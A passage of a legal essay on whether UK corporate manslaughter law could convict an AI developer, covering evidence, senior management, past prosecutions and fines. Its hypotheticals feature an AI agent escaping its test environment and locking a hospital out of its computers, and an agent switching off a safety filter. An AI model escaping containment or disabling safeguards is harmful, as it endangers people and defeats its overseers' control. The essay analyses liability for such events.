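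Evaluation reports, in which a developer's staff or outside testers describe what a model can do and how its safeguards failed, are closer to the letters in Lion Steel, and prosecutors could misuse them in the same way. Large developers publish long documents about the risks of their models, but reading a jury a hundred pages of general warnings would prove little, and the defence could argue that the warnings were deliberately cautious. If the person who approved the release had first received a message reporting that a named safeguard fails against a persistent user, that one message would be stronger evidence than all the general warnings.

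Rivals' practice matters because it shows what was possible. If four comparable companies disconnect their test environments from the internet and the defendant does not, the defendant will struggle to argue that doing so was too difficult. But the evidence will often be patchy, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models and much of their safety work is secret. An expert may have to infer an industry standard from three or four published policies.

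Earlier near misses are probably the strongest evidence, because they remove most of the excuse that the technology is new. Before the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster, the company's ferries had already sailed with their doors open, and managers had not acted on the reports. In the hospital case, engineers had reported an earlier escape from the same test environment a month before. Jurors would not need a theory of AI risk to understand that the company knew its test environment was not secure, could have checked the connection cheaply, and carried on to keep to a schedule. Like the second of the judge's two imaginary companies, it had received only one warning, but a jury could well call its failure gross because the warning was exact and the company had a month to act on it.

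### Low standards and vague rules

If every developer skips the same precaution, a defence expert can truthfully say that the company did what its competitors did. In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), a civil case about shipyard workers who had lost their hearing, the judge held that the employer was not negligent during the years when the whole industry ignored the noise. Its liability began in 1963, when the government published a booklet on the subject. Conduct that is not negligent in civil law cannot be grossly negligent, so a uniformly careless industry may have some protection.

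But the statutory test is what people can reasonably expect, not what companies usually do, and jurors may decide that a whole industry has fallen below it. They are most likely to do so if the danger was well known and the precaution cheap. AI companies are in a worse position than the shipyards because many of their leaders have publicly warned about the dangers of their own products. If nobody yet knows how to make a certain safeguard reliable, that would excuse the weak safeguard, but not necessarily the decision to release the model without a better one. A company that signed the Seoul commitments has accepted that it should sometimes hold a model back. Still, where reasonable experts disagree about whether a precaution works, and no company uses it, a jury is unlikely to find that its absence was truly, exceptionally bad.

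Another objection is that using a company's own rules against it rewards companies for writing vague ones. If a developer promises to delay any model that scores above 20 per cent on a weapons test and then releases one that scores 22, prosecutors can show a clear breach, which they could not do if it had only promised to "take test results into account". DWF's advice after Lion Steel points to a similar risk with warnings, since a company that expects its consultants' reports to be read out in court has a reason to prefer milder ones.

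Breaking an internal rule is evidence of the offence but does not by itself amount to it. A developer that released the model at 22 per cent after finding that the test was faulty, and wrote down its reasons, would be in a reasonable position. DWF recommends keeping this kind of record, which shows what the company did about each warning. A vague policy can also count against the company that wrote it, because jurors may consider whether the company's policies and systems tolerated the failure, and an expert can compare the policy with a rival's precise rule.

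This last reply works only if at least one rival has a precise rule. If every rival's policy is also vague, the company is following industry practice, and the two objections strengthen each other. Evidence in a manslaughter trial cannot solve that problem, but legislation could, by requiring developers to publish specific rules. A 2025 California statute requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so they at least cannot operate without one.

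### Who counts as senior management

Even if the breach is gross, the company is guilty only if the way its senior management managed or organised its activities was "a substantial element" in the breach. The Act defines senior management in nearly the same words that section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 uses for a senior manager, so job titles are not decisive here either. Under the official notes to the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, senior management includes people in strategic and regulatory compliance roles as well as those in the direct chain of command. A developer's head of safety could therefore count as senior management without managing any of the engineers who built the model.

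Prosecutors begin with an organisation chart, and the CPS tells them to consider the organisation's size, layers of management, range of activities and individual job descriptions. Senior management's contribution to the breach must be "substantial". The CPS takes this to mean more than trivial but less than total, and leaves the rest to the jury.

Senior managers do not have to be grossly negligent themselves. Suppose a finance director cuts the monitoring budget, an operations director leaves a safety post empty and a product director brings forward a launch. Each decision may be merely poor. The jury may consider them together, along with mistakes by junior staff, and ask whether the company's conduct as a whole was gross and whether senior management contributed substantially to it. Roper points out that the definition of senior management uses the plural "persons", so several managers'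 failings can count together.

But a single bad decision may not be enough. The CPS draws this from the prosecution of Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust over a patient's death after a caesarean section, and advises that systemic failings are more likely to be relevant. The judge dismissed the charge against the trust but suggested that senior management issues might include the allocation of resources, recruitment and supervision, according to Pinsent Masons' *New sentencing guidelines have shown up shortcomings in corporate manslaughter legislation*. Large companies mostly cause deaths through decisions like these, which executives make about the work of people they may never meet.

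### One factory in ten

While the bill was still a draft, two parliamentary committees imagined a factory in which a failure by very senior management had killed someone. A small company whose only business was that factory would be liable, but a company that owned ten such factories might escape liability, because one factory might not be a substantial part of its activities. Punishing only the smaller company for the same failure is the unfairness that the Act was supposed to remove. The committees also warned of a "perverse incentive" for top managers to delegate safety decisions to junior staff (Thomas, 2005).

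Academic lawyers made similar criticisms when the Act was new. Roper reports that James Gobert, and David Ormerod with Richard Taylor, accepted in 2008 that the test was wider than the old search for a directing mind. But they thought it too restrictive, because prosecutors still had to start by identifying particular people near the top. A 2014 case seems to bear them out. Four men had drowned in a flooded Welsh mine, and the prosecution blamed the mine manager for not checking for water before blasting. The jury acquitted both the manager and the company. In Northumbria University's view, the company's guilt could no longer be separated from the manager's, although nobody doubted that he was senior.

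Roper defends the Act, though she is less enthusiastic about this part of it. She argues that the test has not been the main obstacle to prosecution. Prosecutors have charged large organisations despite it, and the low number of cases is due more to complicated investigations and the ease of settling for a health and safety conviction. Peters & Peters' *Hauling companies into the dock* (2022) likewise found that the uncertain words "significant" and "substantial" had so far caused no problems in corporate manslaughter prosecutions. Roper concedes that the test could treat large and small organisations unequally, and would have preferred liability for management failure in general.

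The evidence that the test works is thin. Almost all the companies convicted have been small, most pleaded guilty, and in several the boss was on site or close to the work, so it was easy to find a senior manager involved. The test would be hardest to meet in large companies with many layers of management, where a prosecutor who expected to fail might never bring the case, leaving no judgment to study. Roper is probably right that other obstacles matter more to the overall numbers, but the test could still prevent cases against these larger companies.

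The example of the ten factories fits some AI developers better than others. A company whose business is one family of models has, in effect, a single factory, and whoever runs the training or release of those models runs a substantial part of the business. The example fits better where AI is one division of a technology conglomerate that also sells advertising, phones and cloud storage. Even then, if the conglomerate has put its AI laboratory in a separate company, prosecutors can charge that company, whose senior management is the laboratory's managers.

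### Tests without senior management

The Law Commission's original proposal covered management failures at any level of seniority. Under its 1996 draft bill, as the Law Gazette summarises it, a corporation would be guilty of "corporate killing" if a "management failure" was one of the causes of a death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected. A management failure meant that the way the company managed or organised its activities did not ensure the health and safety of the people working in or affected by them.

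Under the Law Commission's proposal, a company would be liable for failures in how it managed or organised its work, but not for every employee's mistake. The Law Commission took this distinction from civil cases on an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. In one, workers had failed to tie down a load on a lorry, and the House of Lords treated securing the load as a routine matter that the employer could leave to the foreman. In another, the captain of a tug started the engine without waiting for a deckhand's signal that he had finished untying a rope. The employer was liable because an employer has not provided a safe system if nobody operates it. The Law Commission also wanted the statute to confirm that a management failure could cause a death even if an individual's act was the immediate cause. It reasoned that a company that organises its work as though its employees never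 make mistakes is at fault when one of them does. Parliament kept the words "managed or organised" but added a requirement concerning senior management, and left causation to the general law.

Australia's federal criminal code, enacted in 1995, lets prosecutors prove that a company had the intention, knowledge or recklessness a crime requires by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture of obeying the law. Corporate culture covers the attitudes, policies, rules and practices that exist in the company generally, or in the part of it where the offence took place. Section 8 of Britain's 2007 Act has similar language, but under that Act a bad culture only helps to show how serious a breach was.

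The words about part of a company would cover the committees' example, since the culture of one factory is enough even if the company owns ten. They would also suit an AI company in which one group is much more reckless than the rest. But culture is vague and hard to prove, and a large company can produce plenty of training slides and speeches about safety as evidence of a good one. The test has also had limited use for deaths, because homicide in Australia is mostly a matter of state law, and the states did not readily adopt the test.

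### Who approved it?

In some AI companies, the chief executive and a small committee decide whether to release each major model. Suppose such a committee reads its testers' report that a persistent user can get round the safeguards, releases the model anyway, and someone dies. If the court finds a duty of care and causation, the prosecution should have little trouble proving the senior management element. The committee members are plainly senior managers, and the release decision is itself the alleged breach. The defence could argue that this was one mistaken decision and not a way of managing the business. That argument would be stronger if the committee had ignored its normal procedure than if the procedure allowed it to approve a model with a serious known weakness.

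Personal approval by executives therefore increases a company's exposure, which seems to confirm the committees' fear about delegation. But delegating the decision would not fully protect the company. Choosing who approves releases, with what expertise and under whose supervision, is a senior management decision, and a jury may think that executives who handed their most dangerous decision to an inexperienced product manager organised the company badly. The prosecution would have to prove more, though, because it could no longer rely on a bad release decision by the executives and would have to show that the delegation was at fault.

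The hospital case lies between these two. Whether the head of testing, who kept to the schedule, is senior management depends on whether a small but vital team can be a substantial part of the business. The official notes mention compliance roles, which helps the prosecution. A careful prosecutor would not rest the whole case on her, the way the mining prosecution rested on the mine manager, and would ask why she could make this decision alone. If the executives set the schedule, did not require anyone to report escapes to them and gave nobody else the power to stop a test, their part in the breach could be substantial even if she was too junior to count as senior management.

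Suppose a team of engineers finds that a filter blocking requests about poisons is slowing the model down, so they switch it off and tell nobody. If nothing else went wrong, the company is not guilty, because the failure was entirely at a junior level. Reasonable safeguards would also protect it. A rule that two people must approve such a change, enforced by software and backed by an alarm that goes off when a filter stops working, would probably qualify. A rule that everyone ignored would not, and if senior managers knew that engineers routinely bypassed it, or never checked, their conduct would give the prosecution the "substantial element" it needs. Under the Law Commission's test, proving that the company did not operate its own rule would have been enough.

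If an AI agent switches off the filter, a jury can take account of work that agents organise, because section 1 of the Act refers to how the company's activities "are managed or organised" without saying by whom. But senior management consists of "persons", which excludes an AI agent just as the word "individual" does in section 250. The agent's decisions can therefore never be senior management's contribution to the breach, however much of the company's engineering it runs. As a developer gives its agents more of the work that managers used to do, a prosecutor has fewer human decisions to rely on.

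People still decided to let the agent change safety settings, and decided whether a human would review the changes. If executives approved this as company policy, the case could be easier to prove than the one about the engineers, because the executives chose to rely on a system they knew could act unpredictably and could not blame a disobedient employee for the result. If the agent had access only because a junior engineer accepted a default setting, the prosecution would have to argue that senior managers should have had a policy on what agents may change. That argument would be strong if the company's agents had already tampered with safeguards, but if nothing like it had happened there before, jurors might consider the missing policy an ordinary oversight.

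## What corporate manslaughter prosecutions have achieved

No AI developer appears in any published list of corporate manslaughter cases, so the best evidence of how a prosecution might go comes from the builders, farms, factories and hospitals charged since the 2007 Act came into force. British courts convict two or three organisations in a typical year, nearly all of them small. Most prosecutions of large organisations have failed, and prosecutors can take ten years to bring a charge in complicated cases.

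### How many cases there have been

No official body publishes regular figures, and the fullest count is by an academic. Roper found that by April 2021 prosecutors across the UK had charged 42 organisations and courts had convicted 29 of them, including 20 that pleaded guilty. In the other 13 cases, the organisation was acquitted, a judge dismissed the charge, or prosecutors did not pursue it after a health and safety conviction. The conviction rate was 69 per cent, compared with 27 per cent under the old common law.

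Of the 29 convicted companies, 86 per cent were micro or small (annual turnover of no more than £10 million). Sixteen later went into liquidation or disappeared from the companies register. Their convictions did not necessarily cause this, because some had stopped trading before they were sentenced, and Roper suggests that firms close to insolvency may be the most likely to neglect safety.

*Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter*, the Crown Prosecution Service's reply to a freedom of information request, lists 40 prosecutions and 29 convictions in England and Wales from 2011 to 2023. The busiest year was 2015, when all eight prosecutions succeeded. The table shows none in 2018 or 2019, but Roper records that a jury acquitted a Devon farming partnership in February 2019, so the dates are not wholly reliable. *Deadly oversight*, by the safety campaigner Holder (2024), reports a later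 reply that brought the total to 43 concluded cases and 32 convictions by June 2024.

*Criminal Law in Healthcare (Part 1)*, by the barristers Sikand and Briggs (2025), also counts 32 convictions, but from only 40 prosecutions. Its list attributes the facts and outcome of another company's case to Lion Steel, so the CPS total is safer to use.

There seems to be no official total after June 2024. Kingsley Napley describes three more convictions by August 2026, of a day nursery, a guttering company and UK Athletics, the sport's governing body. Together with the CPS figure and the five convictions Roper found in Northern Ireland, these bring the UK total to at least 40, out of roughly 55 concluded prosecutions.

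### The government's forecast

In 2006 the government predicted 10 to 13 extra prosecutions a year, which it said was 3 or 4 per cent of work-related deaths. Critics have multiplied the annual figure by the years since the Act came into force, giving 130 to 169 expected cases by 2021.

Roper thinks this is unfair for two reasons. The Act was not retrospective and investigations are slow, so no case could have reached court in the first few years. Deaths at work also fell, to an average of 145 a year over the following decade. Three or four per cent of 145 is four to six prosecutions a year, or 40 to 60 over ten years, and the total of 42 is just inside that range.

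Her first correction is sound, but the second probably goes too far. If 10 to 13 prosecutions were 3 or 4 per cent of the deaths, the government must have been counting about 330 deaths a year. Only 247 workers died in 2006/07, so it presumably included some members of the public. Reducing the forecast in proportion to the fall in workers' deaths gives six to eight prosecutions a year, or roughly 60 to 75 over the decade. Prosecutors brought between half and three quarters of that number, a much smaller shortfall than the critics describe.

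### Small defendants and large ones

The first conviction, in February 2011, was of Cotswold Geotechnical, a company with eight employees and a turnover of around £300,000. Its only director was on site shortly before the pit collapse that killed its geologist in September 2008. The prosecution didn't have to trace fault through layers of management, and the trial took only three weeks. The company was fined more than a year's turnover and went into liquidation. Roper calls the case typical in almost every respect, except that most later defendants pleaded guilty.

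By April 2021 only one large company had been convicted of corporate manslaughter: CAV Aerospace, in 2015, after a stack of metal fell on a worker and crushed him. Its turnover was £73 million, and sentencing guidelines class a company as large above £50 million. Commentators often overlook the case, and Roper found a 2018 article stating that no large company had ever been convicted. The case shows that a large company can be convicted, but CAV's turnover was very small compared with the revenue of a leading AI developer.

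Prosecuting a small company can also be difficult. MNS Mining was small, and its manager was underground when the mine flooded in September 2011, drowning four Welsh miners. A jury acquitted the company after a three-month trial in which the prosecution apparently could not prove that the manager had skipped his safety checks. According to Northumbria University, no other corporate manslaughter prosecution up to April 2017 concerned as many deaths.

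The case against Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust, over the death after a caesarean section in October 2012, ended before the jury could reach a verdict. Prosecutors blamed the trust for the way it had recruited and supervised two doctors. In 2016 the judge ruled that there was no case to answer, meaning that no reasonable jury could convict on the prosecution's evidence. Sikand and Briggs quote his view that the alleged failings were "nowhere near" serious enough to be criminal. The evidence of a gross breach was therefore too weak regardless of the requirement that senior management be involved, which critics usually blame when prosecutions of large bodies fail. Defending the case cost the trust nearly £500,000, more than the annual turnover of Cotswold Geotechnical.

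Prosecutors had a stronger case against North East London NHS Foundation Trust. Alice Figueiredo, a 22-year-old patient detained at Goodmayes Hospital, took her own life in July 2015. New Law Journal's *Tragedy could have been avoided* reports that she had already tried to harm herself 18 times with items that staff had still not removed from the ward. The trial lasted over seven months and is believed to be the longest of its kind, according to *NHS Trust Acquitted of Corporate Manslaughter* (2025) by Crown Office Chambers, whose barristers defended the trust. After deliberating for 24 days, the jury unanimously acquitted the trust of corporate manslaughter on 9 June 2025 but convicted it of a health and safety offence.

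The jurors heard the same evidence on both charges. They were satisfied that the trust had exposed patients to risks it could reasonably have prevented, but not that it had committed corporate manslaughter. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody knows whether the jurors doubted the seriousness of the breach, senior management's part in it, or causation. No NHS trust has been convicted of corporate manslaughter.

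Five of the 13 failed prosecutions in Roper's count were against large or very large organisations. CAV Aerospace was the only organisation of that size to be convicted, which makes one conviction in six attempts, compared with 28 in 36 for everyone else. Six cases are too few to give a reliable rate. In three of the five failures, the company also pleaded guilty to a safety offence and the manslaughter charge was left "to lie on file", meaning the prosecution did not proceed with it but the court recorded no acquittal. Even so, the difference is large, and the North East London verdict has since widened it.

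### Ten years to a charge

Simple cases can move quickly. Kingsley Napley reports that a guttering engineer was electrocuted in 2024 and that his employer, Cotswold Rainwater Services, had pleaded guilty and been sentenced by 2026. When several organisations are involved, or the technical evidence is difficult, the police and prosecutors take much longer.

| Case | Date of the deaths | Date of the charge | Interval | Position |
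|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNS Mining | September 2011 | January 2013 | 1 year 4 months | Acquitted, June 2014 |
| Roadford Lake boat | June 2022 | October 2026 | 4 years 4 months | First hearing listed for November 2026 |
| North East London NHS trust | July 2015 | September 2023 | 8 years 2 months | Acquitted, June 2025 |
| Didcot power station | February 2016 | December 2026 | 10 years 9 months | First hearing listed for February 2027 |
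| Grenfell Tower | June 2017 | No decision by October 2026 | More than 9 years | Decision promised by June 2027 |

Two people drowned when a boat designed for wheelchair users capsized on a Devon reservoir while carrying a group from a care home. Civil Society's *Charity charged with corporate manslaughter over boat deaths* (2026) reports that prosecutors have charged the care home and the charity that manages the reservoir.

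At Didcot, four demolition workers died when part of a disused power station's boiler house collapsed. The police gave prosecutors a file of evidence in December 2017, according to Demolition News' *Charges to be brought over Didcot disaster* (2018). Almost nine years later, on 1 December 2026, the CPS charged two companies with four counts of corporate manslaughter each. Inquisitr's *Didcot Power Station collapse* (2026) quotes the CPS as saying that the time taken "reflects the scale of the investigation", in which the police had gathered more than 6,500 exhibits and 90,000 images.

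The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. On 30 September 2026, the police announced that they had submitted their full files to the Crown Prosecution Service (The Star, *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire*, 2026). Corporate manslaughter is among the offences under consideration (Hits Radio, *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people*). Lawyers who spoke to Law360 expect the cases to be difficult because of the many potential defendants and complex chains of responsibility (Law360, *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial*).

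Public anger over disasters was a major reason Parliament passed the 2007 Act. Green lists several from the late 1980s besides the Herald of Free Enterprise, including the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Nearly twenty years later, no court has convicted an organisation under the Act for a disaster of comparable scale.

### Who or what is to blame

In 2015, after the eleventh conviction, the criminologist Steve Tombs argued in the Open University's *Corporate Killing With Impunity* that the Act had "failed dismally". Every convicted company was small or medium-sized and could have been convicted under the old law, and every conviction concerned a single death. Tombs also suspected that prosecutors were dropping charges against directors in return for the company's guilty plea.

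Some of his description is now out of date. CAV Aerospace was convicted later that year, and the later convictions of the building company Martinisation and the food waste recycler Greenfeeds each concerned two deaths. But the description still fits most of the cases. Holder goes further and argues that the Act failed "by design", because it does not punish the people in charge.

Roper accepts that prosecutors could have prosecuted most of the small companies under the old law, but doubts that they would have. They rarely used it when it was the only homicide charge available, even though more people were dying at work then. She attributes the low numbers mainly to how the authorities handle workplace deaths.

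The police lead corporate manslaughter investigations, usually with advice from the Health and Safety Executive, and the CPS decides whether to charge. If the CPS decides against a manslaughter charge, the Executive can bring a safety prosecution. That charge is much easier to prove, since exposing people to an unreasonable risk is enough. About 92 per cent of the Executive's prosecutions succeed. Prosecutors can therefore choose between a probable safety conviction and spending years on a manslaughter case that may fail. Roper thinks there would be more manslaughter prosecutions if the easier charge did not exist.

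Many investigations end without a manslaughter charge. New Law Journal's *Manslaughter rise* (2013) reported that the CPS opened 45 corporate manslaughter cases in 2011 and 63 in 2012, but the CPS's own table lists four prosecutions for the two years combined.

Safety charges are also common after very serious accidents and against very large companies. Holder describes a wall collapse that killed five agency workers at a Birmingham recycling plant, after which the two firms involved were convicted only of safety offences. Three companies, including the builder Laing O'Rourke, were charged under safety law after a site supervisor died in November 2022 during construction of the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station. ONR's *Trial date set for Hinkley Point C fatality prosecution* (2026), a notice from the nuclear safety regulator, gives a trial date in January 2028. Neither case proves that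 prosecutors chose safety charges because they were easier, since the evidence may not have supported a manslaughter charge.

Scotland's record gives Roper's argument some support. The government expected about two prosecutions a year there, but there have been none, although the same statute has produced five convictions in Northern Ireland. Prosecutors' attitudes must explain part of that difference, though Scottish experts had also warned that an offence based on English manslaughter would fit badly with Scots law. Within England, London has had several cases, while some regions have had none. A single specialist part of the CPS handles them all, so Roper suspects that some local police and safety inspectors know the offence better than others.

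The easier charge cannot fully explain the failures against large companies. It is equally available against small companies, and prosecutors still convict most of those they charge with manslaughter. Roper points to money. Maidstone's trust could hire an international law firm and a Queen's Counsel, whereas some tiny companies were convicted in their absence or never entered a plea. Tombs and other critics would point to the Act's requirement of proof against senior management. Nobody can separate the two effects on the present evidence, because the defendants with the most layers of management usually also have the best lawyers.

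### Fewer deaths at work

The Act was meant to prevent deaths, with convictions only a means to that end. Kingsley Napley credits it with a "transformative effect" on how businesses operate. At first sight, the statistics seem to support this. The rate of fatal injuries at work in Great Britain was 0.84 per 100,000 workers in 2006/07. It was 0.5 about five years after Parliament passed the Act, then averaged about 0.45 until a further drop in 2019/20, which the Health and Safety Executive linked partly to the Covid lockdowns.

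But the rate had been falling since the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and Britain was moving from heavy industry to services, where fewer people die. Holder gives a longer series for construction, where 151 workers died in 1990 and 51 in the latest year he had. He attributes a significant part of this fall to campaigners' threats to have bosses jailed, but it also began long before 2007.

The timing also makes it unlikely that prosecutions caused the fall in the overall rate. Most of the fall came in the first five years or so, and by the end of 2012 courts had convicted only three companies. Employers could have become more careful because they feared the new offence before anyone had tested it. If so, the effect would probably have faded as they learned how rarely prosecutors used it, but the rate did not rise again.

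A better test would compare similar workplaces with different chances of prosecution. Scotland, which has had no cases, may not be a fair comparison with England. Roper notes that workers in Scotland are more likely to die at work, but this may be because their jobs are more dangerous. Scottish companies are also subject to the same Act, even though nobody has enforced it there. Roper concludes that the deterrent effect is essentially impossible to calculate. She gives more weight to the public message that a conviction sends, which is a reasonable argument for having the offence but not evidence that it saves lives.

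### What a very large AI developer could expect

If an AI system killed people in Britain tomorrow and its developer was at fault, then judging by past cases, prosecutors would most likely never charge the developer with corporate manslaughter. If they did, it would probably be in the 2030s, and an acquittal or an abandoned charge would be more likely than a conviction. This is a rough guide because it rests on a handful of large defendants, none of which resembled an AI company. As of April 2021, prosecutors had not charged any company listed on a stock exchange.

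In the hospital case, where an escaped AI agent shut down a Leeds hospital's computers, the local police would have to reconstruct a decision made in California from messages, test logs and interviews with engineers. The Didcot case is a better guide to how long this would take than the case of the electrocuted guttering engineer. The delay would also do more damage than in a building case, because a developer may have retired the model and deleted the logs long before a trial. Without the model and logs, experts could not rerun the test to see whether a missing safeguard would have worked.

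The developer could easily afford the kind of defence that the NHS trusts mounted. Half a million pounds is trivial to such a company, and a seven-month trial with rival experts on machine learning would strain the prosecution much more than the defence. Police forces and safety inspectors in some regions have little experience of the offence even on building sites, and they would have less with AI.

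Prosecutors of an AI developer might not have their usual second option of a safety charge, because safety law may not apply to a developer whose staff and servers are all abroad. If Roper is right that this easier charge discourages manslaughter prosecutions, its absence would make prosecutors more willing to bring one. But they would also have no lesser charge to fall back on if the jury acquitted, or to offer in a plea bargain. A developer with a large British office would be more like past defendants, and their cases suggest that it would offer to plead guilty to a safety offence.

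Automation need not prevent a conviction. Sikand and Briggs mention Deco-Pak, which was prosecuted after a robotic packing arm killed a labourer. According to Kingsley Napley, the prosecution alleged that the company had allowed key safety features to be bypassed or disabled, and the jury found it guilty. A developer that knowingly ran an agent with its monitoring switched off would face a similar accusation. The comparison is limited, though, because the packing arm was on the company's own premises and jurors could understand what its guards were for.

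Slow or scattered harm would be harder to prosecute. Northumbria University found that every charge up to April 2017 concerned a one-off incident and none concerned an industrial disease. If a chatbot contributed to a few suicides a year among millions of users, the case would resemble industrial disease more than a one-off incident, and prosecutors would need separate evidence of causation for each death.

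The police would at least investigate a sudden catastrophe. They have spent nine years on Grenfell, and would probably devote similar resources to a disaster caused by AI. Such a disaster might also involve a similarly complicated set of companies, with one training the model, another building a product on it and a third using it carelessly. The CPS's decision on Grenfell, due by June 2027, will therefore be the best indication so far of whether the offence is workable in cases with many deaths and many possible culprits.

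Prosecutors would have much better prospects against a start-up. If the developer in the hospital case had eight employees, and its founder had read the engineers' warning and personally kept the tests running, the case would closely resemble Cotswold Geotechnical. The companies that train the most capable models are much larger.

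## Fines, remedial orders and publicity orders

A court that convicts an organisation of corporate manslaughter can fine it, order it to correct the failings behind the death (a remedial order) and order it to publicise its conviction (a publicity order). There is no maximum fine, but judges in England and Wales normally have to follow a sentencing guideline. Its top band starts at an annual turnover of £50 million, which a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would earn in about half a day.

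### How a judge sets the fine

The Sentencing Council, the official body that writes guidelines for the criminal courts, introduced its corporate manslaughter guideline in February 2016. Judges follow nine steps when sentencing under the guideline, and fines range from £180,000 to £20 million.

At step 1, the judge puts the offence in category A or the less serious category B. Every corporate manslaughter involves a death and serious fault, so the judge compares the offence with other corporate manslaughters. The judge considers how foreseeable serious injury was, how far the organisation fell short, how common such failings were within it, and whether more than one person died or was at high risk of dying. Ignored warnings and earlier near misses make category A more likely.

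At step 2 the organisation's turnover determines a starting point and a range.

| Annual turnover | Category A: starting point (range) | Category B: starting point (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £2 million | £450,000 (£270,000 to £800,000) | £300,000 (£180,000 to £540,000) |
| £2 million to £10 million | £800,000 (£540,000 to £2.8 million) | £540,000 (£350,000 to £2 million) |
| £10 million to £50 million | £3 million (£1.8 million to £7.5 million) | £2 million (£1.2 million to £5 million) |
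| More than £50 million | £7.5 million (£4.8 million to £20 million) | £5 million (£3 million to £12.5 million) |

The judge then adjusts the fine within the range, for example raising it for cost-cutting at the expense of safety or lowering it for a good safety record.

At steps 3 and 4 the judge checks the fine, which must have "a real economic impact" on managers and shareholders. A large profit margin may justify a higher fine and a small one a lower fine, and the judge should normally add any money the organisation made or saved through the offence. The judge considers the fine's effect on staff and customers, but not on shareholders and directors. Steps 5 and 6 allow reductions for helping the prosecution and for pleading guilty, and step 7 covers compensation and remedial and publicity orders. If there are several offences, the judge checks at step 8 that the total sentence is proportionate,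 and at step 9 the judge gives reasons.

These steps leave judges a lot of discretion, as the UK Athletics case shows. Abdullah Hayayei, a Paralympian, died in 2017 when a throwing cage put up without its base plates collapsed on him. UK Athletics was sentenced on 2 June 2026 (Metropolitan Police, *National sports body sentenced for corporate manslaughter*). Its turnover of £13.8 million and an agreed category B gave a starting point of £2 million, but the judge started at £800,000, mainly because more than £8 million of its income was grant money reserved for elite athletes. According to the *Keith Davies (KD) and UK Athletics Limited (UKA) Sentencing Note* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026), the judge then took off £100,000 for mitigation, such as a clean record and later safety reforms, 40 per cent of the remainder because of the organisation's finances and the harm a fine would do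 to its services, and finally about 17 per cent for a late guilty plea. The resulting fine was £350,000, payable over six years.

### Fines so far

Under the old common law, courts fined companies between £4,000 and £90,000 for manslaughter. Roper found that fines imposed under the 2007 Act up to April 2021 ranged from £8,000 to £1.2 million and averaged just over £300,000. In cases decided under the 2016 guideline, the average was just under £400,000.

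The £8,000 fine and costs took everything a small road-sweeping company owned. Northumbria University reports that the judge said a company with a larger turnover would have been fined closer to £1 million. The £1.2 million fine was for two deaths.

A few later fines have been larger. Kingsley Napley reports that Greenfeeds was fined £2 million in 2022, and Crown Office Chambers' *Alutrade Ltd & Ors* (2022) reports the same fine for Alutrade, with four years to pay. In January 2024 a judge fined Ward Recycling £1.75 million for corporate manslaughter and £400,000 for safety offences (Pump Court, *£2.15 million fine for company following corporate manslaughter conviction*, 2024). Other recent fines have ranged from £350,000 to £640,000. Even £2 million is only a tenth of the guideline's top figure, largely because few convicted companies had a turnover above £50 million.

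Some of these fines were too large for the company to survive. Under the guideline, putting an offender out of business may be acceptable in some cases, and the Court of Appeal thought this outcome "unavoidable and inevitable" for Cotswold Geotechnical. In 2014 a judge fined the waste company Sterecycle £500,000 although it was already insolvent. He knew it would pay very little of this, but wanted to "mark society's condemnation". In Lion Steel, by contrast, the judge let the company pay its £480,000 fine in instalments, partly to protect its 142 remaining staff.

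Closing an AI developer might not end the danger, whereas a small building firm's bad working practices usually stop when it closes. A liquidator sells a company's assets to repay its creditors, and a developer's most valuable asset may be the model that caused the deaths. The buyer might know less about the model's faults than the people who trained it.

Turnover can also be a poor measure of an AI company's size. A laboratory with £2 billion from investors but no product yet has almost no turnover, so it falls in the same band as a small local builder. The judge could take its wealth into account at step 3, but from a starting point of £450,000. If only a developer's small British subsidiary is convicted, the judge will normally look at that company's accounts alone, unless prosecutors show that money from the rest of the group is available.

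### Very large organisations

The guideline treats an organisation as "very large" if its turnover very greatly exceeds £50 million, but it has no exact threshold or separate table for such organisations. Gough Square Chambers' *Sentencing VLOs* (2025) records that the courts treated Whirlpool, with a turnover of £700 million, as very large and thought that Tata Steel, with £4 billion, obviously was. The British Safety Council's *Sentencing for health and safety offences* describes a case in which £400 million was enough.

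Until June 2025, the guideline said only that it "may be necessary" to go outside the range for very large organisations. Pump Court's *Big fines may be getting bigger* (2025) interprets the new wording as an expectation that judges will do so. Litchfield, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, thinks it only codifies what judges already did. Litchfield's view fits the reason given in the Sentencing Council's *Miscellaneous amendments to sentencing guidelines 2024* (2024), which was to put the Court of Appeal's advice into the guideline so that judges would not have to look it up. Still, judges may now need to give more justification for staying within the range when they sentence a very large company.

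By April 2026, no court had sentenced a very large organisation for corporate manslaughter. Prosecutors charged the industrial gas supplier Air Products with the offence after two pest controllers died in 2018 in a narrow passageway at a Norfolk chicken factory, where nitrogen from the company's equipment had displaced the oxygen. According to Crown Office Chambers' *Double fatality corporate manslaughter trial of a VLO* (2026), the prosecution dropped the manslaughter charges on the third day of the trial in return for guilty pleas to safety offences. The judge moved the offence up two harm categories to reflect the two deaths and the company's size, and fined Air Products £2,475,000.

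The CPS's *Companies fined over £2m after deaths of pest controllers at chicken factory* records that the factory's owner, Banham Poultry, which had gone into liquidation, was fined £900 for the same deaths.

The safety guideline has several harm categories, so a judge can easily allow for a company's size by moving up a category. Corporate manslaughter has only categories A and B. If a very large company's offence is already in category A, the judge has to choose a figure above the range.

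### A fine for the hospital case

Suppose a court convicts the developer whose escaped AI agent locked a Leeds hospital out of its computers, and the developer's annual revenue is $50 billion, or about £37.5 billion at $1.33 to the pound. The top of the guideline range, £20 million, is about 0.05 per cent of that, or less than five hours' revenue.

The offence would probably be in category A, because two people died and engineers had reported a similar escape a month earlier. That would make the starting point £7.5 million, before any increase for the company's size. The court could choose the increase by taking the same share of turnover as in earlier cases, but the results vary enormously.

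| Organisation | Offence | Turnover | Fine | Share of turnover | Same share of £37.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Athletics | Corporate manslaughter | £13.8 million | £350,000 | 2.5% | £950 million |
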